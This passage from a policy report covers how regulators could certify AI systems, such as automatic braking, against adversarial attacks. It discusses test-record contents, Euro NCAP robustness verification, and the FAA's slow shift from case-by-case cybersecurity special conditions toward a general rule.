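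- what the attackers knew, what they could change and by how much
- which attacks they tried, how often and for how long, including those that failed
- the weather, light, speed and distance, or for a scan, the machine and the type of patient
- the results without an attack, for the same cases
- how often each safeguard failed, and how often they failed together
- the physical outcome, such as whether the car hit the dummy and at what speed.

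Even small differences in procedure can spoil a comparison. Euro NCAP's separate bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), sets out the conditions for checking the new difficulties in its tests. By July, in the first year of the tests, the bulletin had reached version 1.2. NIST's list of attacks could supply shared names for the attacks in the record.

An authority could then have two laboratories test the same brake. If their results differ widely, the method isn't ready; otherwise, the authority can use it to compare products. Suppose the brakes of eight makers fail in between 1% and 12% of attacks. The committee would know that 2% is achievable and could ask what the better brakes have in common. It would still have to decide whether 2% is safe enough, and it should be wary of a pass mark that most of the industry already meets. Statistical certification could help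 with ordinary faults, but the failure rate under attack needs its own limit.

Aviation regulators have moved from case-by-case conditions toward a general rule for another security problem, electronic intrusion into aircraft systems. The FAA began with special conditions for the Boeing 787, according to The Record. It has set such conditions case by case since 2009, which makes certification longer and more expensive, according to CPO Magazine's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Rules for Aircrafts to Maintain Airworthiness Certification*. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed turning this practice into general design standards with the same level of safety. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the risks, and reduce them where necessary.

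Years of issuing special conditions gave the FAA requirements that it had already applied to real aircraft. They also made the general rule less urgent, because aircraft could get approval without it. On 1 June 2026, the agency was still issuing special conditions and had not submitted a final rule for White House review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). It had issued the first of these special conditions about 17 years earlier. Authorities that set interim conditions for AI could avoid such a delay by giving each condition an expiry date and requiring themselves to turn it into a general rule, change it or drop it by then.
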